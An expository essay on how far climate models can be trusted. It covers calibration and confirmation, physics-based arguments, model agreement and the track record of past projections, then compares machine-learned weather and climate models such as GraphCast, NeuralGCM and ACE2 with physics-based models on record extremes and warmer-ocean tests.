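Many climate scientists hold that observations used to tune a model can't also count as evidence for it. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl rejected this rule in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). In their Bayesian approach, evidence favors whichever hypothesis made that evidence more probable. The hypothesis being tested is the general form of a model, before its parameters are set.

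Suppose two designs, P and Q, each have ten equally plausible parameter settings. Five of P's settings reproduce the observed warming, but only one of Q's does. After tuning, both match the record equally well, but the record was five times as probable under P as under Q. Someone who had thought the two designs equally likely should now give P a probability of 83 percent, so the observations used for tuning also provide evidence for P.

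The philosopher Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 that a successful prediction can still support a model more than a match obtained by tuning. Modelers can often tune a model to match observations by making its errors cancel, so such a match is weaker evidence that the model represents the causes correctly. If a model matches observations that played no part in its development, canceling errors are a less likely explanation.

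Steele and Werndl are right that no general rule forbids using data twice, but their calculation requires knowing how many plausible settings would have failed. Modelers rarely know this, because running them all would take too much computation, and they may also change the model's form when a result looks wrong. In the Hamburg case, even the partial record shows that the developers went from about 7 K to 2.8 K mainly by changing uncertain cloud parameters, so the design could have produced very different amounts of past warming. By Steele and Werndl's reasoning, its eventual match to observed warming is weak evidence for the design.

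Hourdin and colleagues suggest using this flexibility to get stronger evidence. Modelers could build versions with very high and very low sensitivities, tune each to match past warming, and then run them under the conditions of the last ice age or the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. If a version failed badly there, that would count against its sensitivity, since nobody would have tuned it to those climates.

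## How far the physics of the parts supports trust in the whole

Modelers tune uncertain numbers until the whole model resembles the observed climate, so that resemblance can't be their only reason to trust the model in a climate nobody has observed. Physics is supposed to supply another reason. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The laws of physics hold in any climate.
2. The program approximates those laws closely enough.
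3. Where the program uses parameterizations instead, the errors they cause stay within known limits.
4. Scientists can therefore use the model for climates unlike any in their data.

Nobody in this debate doubts that a warmer world will obey conservation of energy, but the rest of the argument is open to question. How close an approximation has to be depends on its use. An error in the energy budget that barely affects a ten-day forecast can noticeably shift a model's long-run temperature. Even if every part of a model works well alone, the whole might fail because of how the parts interact.

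### What "based on physics" means

Loehle (2017), in *The epistemological status of general circulation models*, distinguishes testing a theory from using it to calculate something. Physicists test their laws under controlled conditions, such as a vacuum. To calculate what happens outside the laboratory, they have to add approximations, estimated starting conditions and numerical methods, which limit how accurate the result can be. For example, Newton's laws hold for a feather falling through the air of a room, but nobody can predict its path there as they can in a vacuum. Loehle concludes that a tool for calculation is more or less accurate, rather than true or false, and that people have to test it to find out how accurate it is.

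He is right that true laws do not guarantee an accurate model, but some of his other points are weaker. He stresses that mathematicians have no general solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, and warns that models may therefore violate conservation laws. But forecasters compute good weather forecasts from approximations to those equations every day, and modelers can measure how much energy a model gains or loses.

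Loehle's best evidence is an experiment that Bjorn Stevens and Sandrine Bony described in 2013. Several models simulated an imaginary planet covered entirely by water, with prescribed sea temperatures. The models still disagreed about where clouds and rain would change when the water was warmer. Neither continents nor ocean currents could explain the disagreement, so it came from how the models, all based on the same physics, represent the atmosphere.

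### Independent evidence for the parts

In her half of the paper by Lloyd and Parker, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that scientists can support a model by testing its parts separately. They measure the optical properties of air and water in the laboratory and observe clouds and radiation in the field. The turbulence functions from the Kansas wheat field are another example. Lloyd holds that a model deserves more trust when more of its parts have been tested this way, in addition to any trust it earns by matching the climate. This supports the claim that errors from parameterizations are limited, because a formula's success in field tests doesn't depend on an opposite error elsewhere in the model.

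The historian Paul Edwards objected to building observations into a model's formulas. He argued that physicists normally explain large-scale phenomena by smaller-scale processes, and a formula fitted to large-scale statistics does not do that. He also wanted modelers to keep the data in a model entirely separate from the data used to test it. Lloyd replies that nobody runs a climate model to test the laws of mechanics, so its formulas don't all have to follow from those laws. Scientists are testing a description of the climate, and good measurements can support that description as well as theory can. Scientists can also use one part of their data to build the model and another to test it.

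Lloyd's reply works for the present climate, but for a warmer one, derivation from a law supports a formula better than measurement does. A field campaign tests a formula only under the conditions the researchers encountered, whereas a law gives a reason to expect the formula to hold elsewhere. Evidence for a formula is also weaker if modelers later change its numbers to improve the whole model. David Randall and Bruce Wielicki have recommended testing each parameterization under many conditions and then leaving it unchanged while testing the complete model. The Hamburg developers instead adjusted entrainment to lower their model's climate sensitivity.

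Lloyd also thinks climate scientists undervalue the variety of their evidence. Peter Gleckler and colleagues compared models and found that one that simulates one variable accurately usually doesn't simulate another equally well. Success with several variables is therefore stronger evidence than success with one. One of Lloyd's examples is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Models matched its observed change, which modelers had not used to develop them. She also cites warming of the lower atmosphere together with cooling above it. Loehle points to a more specific prediction, that the air high above the tropics should warm especially strongly. In 2017 he judged that observations had not confirmed this but were too uncertain to disprove it.

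### Whether credit and blame can be divided

Lloyd's argument works only if the parts can be considered one at a time. In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that climate scientists can't do this. O'Loughlin explains and disputes their reasoning in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023).

The parts of a climate model interact while it runs, so nobody can get the final climate by adding up the results of the separate parts. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity." Suppose a cloud formula produces slightly too little low cloud. More sunlight then reaches the sea, the warmer sea changes the winds, and the winds change how much moisture the cloud formula receives at the next step.

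Programmers also sometimes add a kludge, an inelegant fix that works for reasons they do not fully understand. Later programmers build other parts around it, which makes it hard to remove. A part can therefore work with the parts around it without being correct. Something like this happened in Hamburg, where correcting programming errors doubled the model's climate sensitivity. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that parameterization and tuning, which modelers can't entirely avoid, weaken the separation between parts.

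Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that evidence supports or counts against a model only as a whole, a position philosophers call confirmation holism. If they are right, scientists cannot say how much each part contributes to a model's success or failure, and a cloud formula's good record in the field would be weak evidence about a model in which modelers had adjusted it to fit everything else. As evidence, they cite early projects in which many groups ran the same experiments. The organizers had hoped to trace the models' errors to particular parts, but mostly had to postpone that work.

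O'Loughlin answers that scientists do trace errors to parts. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research, new data on emissions made a model's surface too warm. Scientists there ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was how it produced clouds in response to airborne particles. Lenhard and Winsberg could say that nobody has shown whether clouds caused 50 or 100 percent of the error. O'Loughlin objects that one could say this about any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against their claim. He also suggests that the early comparison projects had trouble because they involved dozens of models from different institutions, and no one person knew them all well.

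The Colorado case shows that such diagnosis is possible, but a single diagnosis can take a lot of work, and most users of a model's projections could not repeat it. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is still a good reason not to assume that a part tested alone will perform as well inside the whole model.

### Three kinds of understanding

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of understanding that can support trust in a model.

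*Instrumental understanding* is knowing how well the model did on some test, such as its average error in simulating rainfall.

*Statistical understanding* is knowing how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, and whether that dependence makes sense. For instance, one neural network adds local detail to coarse climate data. Researchers found that its predictions of air temperature near the ground in North America depended most on the temperature of the air higher up, which is plausible.

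*Component-level understanding* is the ability to identify which part of a model causes a success or failure. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues found that several atmosphere models implied that the ocean carried heat toward the equator instead of the pole in part of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the models' clouds, which affect how much energy reaches the sea. When they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed effect and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed toward the pole.

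A later case is CESM2, an American model whose climate sensitivity was too high. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues reported that it became unstable when they simulated the last ice age. The problem disappeared when the model used its older scheme for cloud droplets and ice crystals. Scientists then found and corrected wrong particle concentrations in the new scheme. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a conference abstract, considers whether Lenhard and Winsberg's argument undermines attempts to repair highly sensitive models piece by piece. The repair of CESM2 suggests that such attempts can sometimes succeed.

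A diagnosis like this justifies more trust than a good test score because it helps scientists judge untested cases. If they knew only that CESM2 failed when simulating an ice age, they couldn't tell which of its other results to doubt. Knowing that the cause was the concentration of cloud particles gives them reason to doubt its results for cold clouds, but no new reason to doubt its calculation of the forcing from carbon dioxide in clear air.

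Physics also supports trust in a way that is missing from the four-step argument. Most parts of a climate model correspond to something in the world, such as rising plumes or falling ice, so scientists have some idea how each part should behave and can compare it with separate observations. This helps even with parameterizations that no one can derive from a physical law.

But if changing a part improves the model, that doesn't prove the part was wrong, because the change might cancel an error elsewhere. Gleckler and colleagues had a stronger case than most because they put in observations, where modelers usually try another uncertain formula. O'Loughlin and colleagues also accept that the effects of the parts don't simply add up, and that some properties of the whole model, including its climate sensitivity, may not be fully explainable.

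### Agreement among models

Climate scientists often gain confidence in a result when several models agree on it. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onward and found 118 articles that relied on such agreement. They found hardly any discussion of whether the models were independent.

The reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give the same answer, the simplifications probably didn't produce it.

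Agreement between models is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about whether a region will get wetter or drier. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2 percent of the time and all three wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is only about 1.5 percent. But if the same convection scheme determines all three answers, the models will always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 20 percent. Pirtle and colleagues compare this second case to looking at one slide through several very similar microscopes.

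Independence between models is difficult to measure. Gab Abramowitz and Hoshin Gupta proposed treating models as more independent when their outputs differ more. Pirtle and colleagues point out that two models that both match the real climate would then count as dependent, even if they do so in different ways. They recommend also comparing the models' assumptions about causes.

Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, grants that many climate models are variants of one another, but her argument relies on more than their agreement. Climate models differ in how they treat clouds, the ocean and particles in the air, but they share equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. The models reproduce the warming of the late twentieth century, and separate evidence supports many of their other assumptions. Lloyd argues that together these findings support the shared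 equations, and therefore the claim that greenhouse gases are a cause of the warming.

This is convincing for greenhouse gases, partly because spectroscopists have tested their absorption without any climate model. It gives much less support to projections of how much the planet will warm. The 11 models in Jeffrey Kiehl's comparison matched past warming despite their different sensitivities, but they also differed by up to a factor of three in the forcing from airborne particles. Kiehl thought this would matter less in the future, when greenhouse gases should outweigh the particles. That is a fair point about forcing, but differences in climate sensitivity matter more as the forcing grows.

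Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, consider what a model's match to observations and its agreement with other models can show. They recommend also asking how well background knowledge supports the model, and making that part of the case explicit. Physical theory can give a reason to expect that whatever produced the match will still operate in a new climate. But they hold that accuracy, agreement and background knowledge together do not strictly guarantee that a model is adequate for long-term projections. They treat all three as reasons to think it is adequate, which further information can strengthen. The four-step argument is also best understood as a reason for trust, since nobody can prove that its approximations are close enough for every use.

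### Possibilities or probabilities

In 2007, Richard Seager and colleagues reported that 18 of 19 models projected a drier southwestern United States over the next century. According to Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), collections of models sample uncertainty in starting conditions, parameters and model design. But scientists don't draw the models at random from all those they could reasonably build, and Lloyd describes such collections as based on convenience. Agreement among 18 of 19 models therefore doesn't mean that drying has a 95 percent probability.

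Climate model projections probably cover too narrow a range. Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti observed that once scientists are satisfied with a model, they rarely look for other parameter values that match the past equally well but give a different future. Stainforth (2007) called for reassessing how people use complex climate models to predict conditions decades or more ahead. Joel Katzav proposes treating the models' long-range results as possible futures, without attaching probabilities.

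Knutti (2017) explains why it is difficult to assign probabilities to climate projections. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts repeatedly, so they know how often it rains when they forecast a given chance of rain. Climate scientists can measure how well a model simulates today's rainfall, but they have not agreed on how much weight that score should give the model's projection. Confidence in a projection therefore has to come largely from the developers' understanding.

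The IPCC gives probabilities for climate sensitivity, not just a list of possible values. Someone designing a sea wall needs to know that the evidence makes a sensitivity of 11 K far less likely than one of 3 K, and a list alone would not show this.

Katzav's approach also needs some judgment about the models. If a model with a known false assumption produces a particular future, the real climate may still be unable to produce it. At most, scientists have not ruled that future out. Probabilities make sense where evidence from outside the models limits the answer, as it does for global temperature. Scientists often have much less such evidence for rainfall in one region, so Katzav's caution is easier to defend there.

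### The record of past projections

Scientists have been publishing projections of global warming since 1970, so some are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterward. It followed each one from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first.

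In the first comparison, of warming over time, ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly, which says nothing about their physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing:

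implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF the change in forcing from human causes, and 3.7 W/m² the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from 2 W/m² of forcing, but the world had 1.5 W/m² of forcing and warmed by 0.75 °C. The projected warming was too high, yet the implied response is 1.85 °C in both cases. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

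The best-known example is the projection that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 percent faster than it really did, mainly because they expected more methane and halocarbons, which include the gases once common in refrigerators. The warming they projected per unit of forcing was too high by only roughly a fifth, which was within the uncertainty.

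The correction made some projections look worse. Manabe's 1970 projection matched later temperatures well, but it contained two errors that roughly canceled. It assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing immediately, ignoring the time the ocean takes to warm, so its warming per unit of forcing was rather high. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was rather low. Wallace Broecker, whose 1975 projection also did well, published a 2017 article titled "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons."

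Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with observations, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than predicting no change. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, whose model had an unusually low climate sensitivity, scored lowest for warming over time.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
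|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all the projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

RealClimate concluded in a post on the study that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons." The record supports the physics of global warming. In the early 1970s, many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming that followed. Scientists who started from the forcing of carbon dioxide mostly predicted it, and they could not have tuned their models to temperatures that had not yet occurred. The record also weakens Loehle's point that models and observed surface temperatures had diverged after 2000. The IPCC's 2001 projection was consistent with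 observations through 2017, though so short a period makes this a weak test.

The count of 14 out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds. Scientists know the real forcing only roughly, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Some of the 17 are different scenarios from the same model, so they are not separate tests. Most of the early projections, and the main ones in the first three IPCC reports, came from simple energy-balance calculations. Three-dimensional models often supplied the climate sensitivity for these calculations, but the study did not directly test their simulated winds and rain. It therefore gives good evidence about the planet's energy balance but hardly any about the detailed output of a modern climate model.

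### Where the trust came from

This record can't be what first persuaded people to trust climate models. Hansen presented his projections to the United States Senate in 1988, and the IPCC published its first report in 1990. Both came too early for much comparison between projected and observed warming. Hausfather and colleagues say theirs was the first systematic review of the old projections.

People cited physics as one reason to trust climate models, but it may not have been the most important reason. Lloyd notes that when the IPCC evaluated models in 2007, it mainly compared them with observations and with one another, and did not emphasize how far their formulas followed from theory. In a 1999 article subtitled "Data-laden Models, Model-filtered Data," Edwards described how modelers build observations into their formulas and scientists use models to turn scattered measurements into global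 data. The models and the data therefore gained credibility partly from each other.

In 1998, Simon Shackley and colleagues argued that large climate models and international climate policy had developed together and strengthened each other's position. In their account, the models became dominant partly because they produced the kind of global projections policymakers wanted. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modelers and reported in 2005 that they were sometimes less able than some users to see their own models' shortcomings. This is a problem for Knutti's view that confidence has to come from the developers' understanding, because developers may be too attached to a model to judge it well.

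These histories show that a community's confidence in a model is poor evidence of how much the model's physics contributes. They don't show that the trust was mistaken, since people can come to trust a sound model for social reasons. The later record suggests that for global temperature the trust was largely deserved.

### Global warming and regional rainfall

The four-step argument is strongest for the claim that more carbon dioxide will warm the Earth. Scientists can calculate the forcing from spectroscopy, and clouds or some other part of the climate would have to offset nearly all of it to prevent warming. Neither past climates nor the record since 1970 suggests such an offset.

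The argument is weaker for the amount of warming, which depends heavily on clouds. The regional pattern of warming also depends on winds and ocean currents. Loehle reports that Ronald Stouffer and Manabe checked a pattern they had projected in 1989 and found good qualitative agreement in some regions but not all.

The laws constrain regional rainfall much less. If a belt of heavy rain moves 300 km north, places along its northern edge get wetter and places along its southern edge get drier, though the planet's total rainfall may not change. A model can put the belt in the wrong place and still conserve water and energy. In the experiment on the water-covered planet, models disagreed about such changes even when they had the same sea temperatures.

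Averaging the models does not solve this. If one model projects 20 percent more rain in one region and 20 percent less in the next, and another model projects the reverse, their average shows no change in either place. Knutti and his coauthors warn that the true change in rainfall is very likely to be larger than such an average suggests. A water manager in Arizona therefore has strong reasons to plan for a hotter climate. The agreement of 18 models is a weaker reason to prepare for a drier one, and it doesn't justify planning around a single figure for the loss of rain.

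## What happens when the equations are removed

Researchers can now find out how much the equations in a climate model contribute by comparing it with machine-learned weather models, which have no equations of motion. These models often forecast ordinary weather better than the best physics-based programs. Researchers have recently tested some of them on record-breaking weather, and have tested similar climate models with oceans up to 4 K warmer than today's.

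### How a machine-learned weather model works

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Observations leave many gaps, so ECMWF combines them with a physics-based forecasting model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals over several decades.

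During training, the engineers give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and compare its output with ERA5 a few hours later. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, give the formula for one network, ACE2. Its training minimizes the average error

L = (1/N) Σ ‖x(t + 6 hours) − f(x(t), b(t), θ)‖²,

where x is the state of the atmosphere, b the outside conditions such as sea temperature, f the network, θ its weights and N the number of examples. A computer adjusts the weights over and over to make L smaller. The formula contains no law of motion, so the network can reflect such laws only through regularities in the data.

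The forecaster enters today's weather, the network predicts the weather a few hours later, and that prediction is fed back in to produce the next one. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network. A physics-based program that moves forward 10 to 30 minutes at a time needs 480 to 1,440 steps, which is one reason the networks need much less computing.

Weather suits this method well. Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, point out that forecasters have abundant data and that the statistics of the weather barely change over a few weeks. Forecasters can also check every forecast within days. By 2023, the best networks matched or beat leading physics-based models in these checks. The researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*,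 that some major forecasting centers already use the networks alongside physics-based models. The case for using the networks depends on their scores, since nobody can derive their forecasts from physical laws. Climate modelers, by contrast, have no observations of 2100 to train a network on.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the dynamical core and uses a neural network for some or all of the parameterizations. NeuralGCM (2024) replaces all of them, including the radiation code. At each step, the core computes how winds carry heat and moisture, and the network adds its estimate of everything else. The developers trained the two together on forecasts of six hours to five days, adjusting the network to make up the difference between the core's output and ERA5. The network may therefore also learn to compensate for errors in the core, much as a tuned cloud parameter can hide an error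 elsewhere in a climate model.

Other hybrids replace only one parameterization. Heuer (2026), for example, uses detailed simulations to train networks that represent convection. This spares the modeler from choosing the shape of the formula in advance, as Sundqvist did for cloud cover. But Lai and colleagues warn that unless scientists understand what such a network has learned, they can't work out when it will remain accurate in a warmer climate.

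### Forecasting record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three machine-learned models on weather more extreme than their training data: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and compared all five systems with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

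For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica, the researchers found the highest temperature in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The August record, for example, was the highest of 4,836 values, four a day over 39 Augusts. Any higher August value in 2018 or 2020 counted as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records similarly. In 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures they checked that year was a heat record, so a model could forecast all the records badly and still have an excellent average score.

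Over all of 2020, the three main machine-learned models forecast wind speed better than HRES at nearly every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature better at most lead times. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, though no Fuxi forecasts were available for that year.

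The machine-learned forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A forecast that could never exceed an old record of 40 °C, for instance, would be 1 °C too low on a 41 °C day and 5 °C too low on a 45 °C day. Tandon notes that the 2021 heatwave in northwestern North America broke some local records by up to 5 °C. HRES's error for cold records barely changed with the margin, and it only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records.

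The machine-learned models also forecast too few records and tended to get the same ones wrong, perhaps because they shared training data. Agreement among them would therefore have been weak evidence that no record was coming.

Testing models only on events that turned out to be extreme can favor a model that forecasts too many extremes, since a model that predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by also comparing HRES with the operational GraphCast on occasions when both had forecast a record. HRES still did better, as it did when they scored it and the operational networks against the same data. But there were far fewer separate events than records, because one heatwave can break records in many neighboring cells.

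### Averaging, newer models and the Dubai rain

Something other than the missing equations might cause the soft cap. Each of the three networks produces a single forecast, and engineers often train such networks to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 30 m/s. A forecast of 20 m/s is always wrong by 10, for an average squared error of 100. A forecast of 30 m/s is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average squared error of 200. Training on squared error therefore favors the forecast of 20 m/s.

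Newer probabilistic models avoid this by producing several possible outcomes instead of one. Olivetti called the three tested models an "older generation" and said developers claim the newer ones capture extremes better. Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data, but did not test them. Their results suggest that averaging isn't the whole explanation. Averaging should do the most damage several days ahead, when the outcome is most uncertain, but the networks lagged furthest behind HRES at short range.

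GraphCast also forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network can handle an event that is new to one region if its training data include similar extremes from other regions. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues distinguish such "translocation" from extrapolation in the title of their 2025 paper on the Dubai forecast. But the heat records in the 2026 study were also local, and the networks still underestimated them, so training on other regions does not always help.

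### An ocean 2 K warmer

A record-breaking day is still part of today's climate. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* (2025), Bosong Zhang and Timothy Merlis tested three machine-learning models in a warmer one. They ran each model for ten years over a sea at today's temperatures and for another ten over a sea 2 K warmer everywhere, a kind of test climate scientists have long used on conventional models. They also ran AM4, an American physics-based model, for comparison.

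One of the three was NeuralGCM. The second, ACE2, has no dynamical core, but its developers built in rules that conserve the mass of the air and its water vapor. The third, NVIDIA's cBottle, takes the average sea temperature for a month and generates independent possible states of the atmosphere, instead of stepping forward in time. All three had learned from ERA5 and reproduced today's average climate reasonably well, but their responses to the warmer sea differed a lot.

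| Response to a sea 2 K warmer | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra warming over land | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extra warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Much too weak | Much too weak |
| Increase in extreme tropical rain, per K | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Net effect on the planet's energy | Loss | No output | Smaller loss | Gain |

Land normally warms more than the sea, partly because dry surfaces have less water to evaporate. In ACE2, some land areas warmed and others cooled. NeuralGCM simulated the extra warming over land but underestimated warming near the poles. Zhang and Merlis suggest that NeuralGCM's dynamical core helped it simulate the extra land warming, because the core lets winds even out temperatures high above land and sea.

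The tropical upper atmosphere should also warm more than the surface, since warmer air carries up more vapor, which releases more heat when it condenses. This should strengthen the high-altitude westerly winds, because the equations of motion link winds to differences in temperature. NeuralGCM simulated both changes. In ACE2 and cBottle, the wind changes had no clear relation to the existing winds, and at some latitudes the simulated winds implied a net flow of air through the ground.

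The most serious failure was in cBottle's energy balance. A planet that warms should lose energy overall, which eventually stops the warming. cBottle emitted more infrared radiation over the warmer sea, but it reflected so much less sunlight that the planet gained energy. If the sea in the model could have responded, it would have kept warming without limit. Zhang and Merlis call this physically unrealistic.

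Researchers also warmed separate patches of the ocean in cBottle, and the simulated planet lost energy as it should. The historical data contain many regional warm spells, such as El Niño events in the Pacific, but no uniform warming of 2 K. cBottle thus failed on the uniform warming test, which went well beyond its training data.

The comparison doesn't show that NeuralGCM's energy balance was right, because the model doesn't output radiation at the top of the atmosphere. NeuralGCM became unstable with the warmed sea temperatures that Zhang and Merlis had prepared for ACE2, so they used a different set. The model also drifted and eventually failed on several types of NVIDIA chip, so they completed the runs on Google hardware.

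### Why the rainfall came out well

Global rainfall rose by roughly 3 percent per degree of warming in all three models, about as much as in AM4. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the pattern in which wet regions generally get wetter and dry regions drier. cBottle doesn't output evaporation, so Zhang and Merlis couldn't check it for this pattern. None of the three models had been trained on data from a world with an ocean 2 K warmer throughout.

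Zhang and Merlis explain this by pointing to two relations already present in today's climate. Warm places show how much more vapor warm air can hold, and wet days show how rain depends on vapor. In the tropics, little rain usually falls until a column of air holds enough vapor to make a layer of water about 50 mm deep, after which rainfall rises steeply. A network that has learned both relations can combine them to predict more rain in a warmer world.

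But the second relation changes with warming. Warmer air can hold more vapor before it becomes saturated, so heavy rain should start at a higher vapor content. This threshold rose in all three models, though by different amounts, and NeuralGCM's rise of about 10 mm was the closest to AM4's. Too small a rise produces too much rain, but all three models also added too little rain in the wettest air, which partly canceled that error. Their success with rainfall is evidence that networks can generalize, but the global totals were more accurate than the relations behind them.

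### NeuralGCM with 3 and 4 K of warming

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM with more warming and more simulations. They treated warming of 3 and 4 K as outside the training range because sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 K from year to year. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of 2 and 4 K, and 20 one-year simulations at each whole degree from 1 to 4 K. They compared the results with seven physics-based models from CMIP6 that had simulated 4 K of warming.

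| Simulation | Warming of the air near the surface, per K of sea warming | Increase in rainfall, per K |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, 4 K | 1.05 K | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 2 K, 36 years | 0.97 K | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 4 K, 36 years | 0.75 K | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, 3 K, one year | 0.89 K | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, 4 K, one year | 0.89 K | 3.7% |

With the sea surface 4 K warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 4.2 K in the physics-based models but by only 3.0 K in NeuralGCM's long runs. Chen and colleagues expected NeuralGCM to warm too little because it has no land surface to add to the warming. The missing land surface may explain part of the gap, but not why the gap was so much smaller at 2 K. They also report that NeuralGCM's developers had already found that its response at 4 K didn't match physical expectations.

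NeuralGCM's winds were less accurate than its global averages. In the physics-based models, the belts of westerly wind in both hemispheres moved toward the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, the northern belt did not move significantly, and the southern one moved 0.64 degrees toward the equator instead. A dynamical core doesn't guarantee accurate winds, because the winds also depend on the heating that the network supplies.

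NeuralGCM also cooled the air around the bottom of the tropical stratosphere too much. Chen and colleagues think this reflects a correlation in the historical record, in which the lower stratosphere cooled as the sea warmed. Rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone caused most of that cooling, but NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so it could have learned to associate the cooling with the warmer sea. Without carbon dioxide as an input, it also cannot calculate the forcing from a doubling of the gas.

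### Trends since 1981

The clearest evidence against the need for a dynamical core comes from simulations of the recent past. Rucker and colleagues gave ACE2 and NeuralGCM the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, ran each model 37 times, and compared its trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5. Both models simulated the Arctic's faster warming at least as well as physics-based models did. They also reproduced the warming high above the tropics, which physics-based models exaggerated. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to represent convection better than conventional schemes do.

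ACE2 matched the warming at different heights outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM did, despite having no dynamical core. Neither model reproduced the drying of the American Southwest, nor did the physics-based models.

These trends did not test extrapolation, because much of the period was in the training data and the observed sea temperatures determined much of the warming. Still, both models were trained on forecasts no more than a few days long, so their success with trends over 34 years was not guaranteed.

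ACE2 reproduced the past warming high above the tropics but produced far too little of it over a uniformly warmer sea. This may be because Zhang and Merlis held carbon dioxide, one of ACE2's inputs, constant at about 370 ppm. In the historical data, carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together, so the network might have learned to link some of the warming caused by the sea to carbon dioxide instead. Nobody has shown that this is the cause. Whatever the reason, nobody could have told from ACE2's good match to past trends how it would respond in the warmer climate.

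### What the comparisons isolate

None of these studies trained the same network on the same data with and without a dynamical core, which would have been the cleanest test of what the equations contribute. Unlike GraphCast, HRES has physical equations, but it also has a finer grid and no training objective that favors averages. ACE2 and NeuralGCM are easier to compare because both were trained on ERA5 to minimize similar errors. But NeuralGCM has more atmospheric layers and no carbon dioxide input, and it was trained on different years and longer forecasts. Zhang and Merlis acknowledge that NeuralGCM's better results in the upper atmosphere may come from its training instead of its dynamical core.

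The reference models are also imperfect. No one has observed an ocean 2 K warmer everywhere, so AM4's output serves as the reference. This is reasonable for land warming, where theory and other models support AM4. It is less reasonable for reflected sunlight, where the results of physics-based models differ, though a model whose planet gains energy as it warms is wrong whichever reference is used.

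Training data matter. According to Zhang and Merlis, a version of ACE2 trained on physics-based simulations of several climates did produce extra warming over land. When the simulations also included different levels of carbon dioxide, ACE2 reproduced the cooling of the stratosphere. ACE2 had no dynamical core in either case, so a network doesn't have to solve the equations of motion to simulate these changes.

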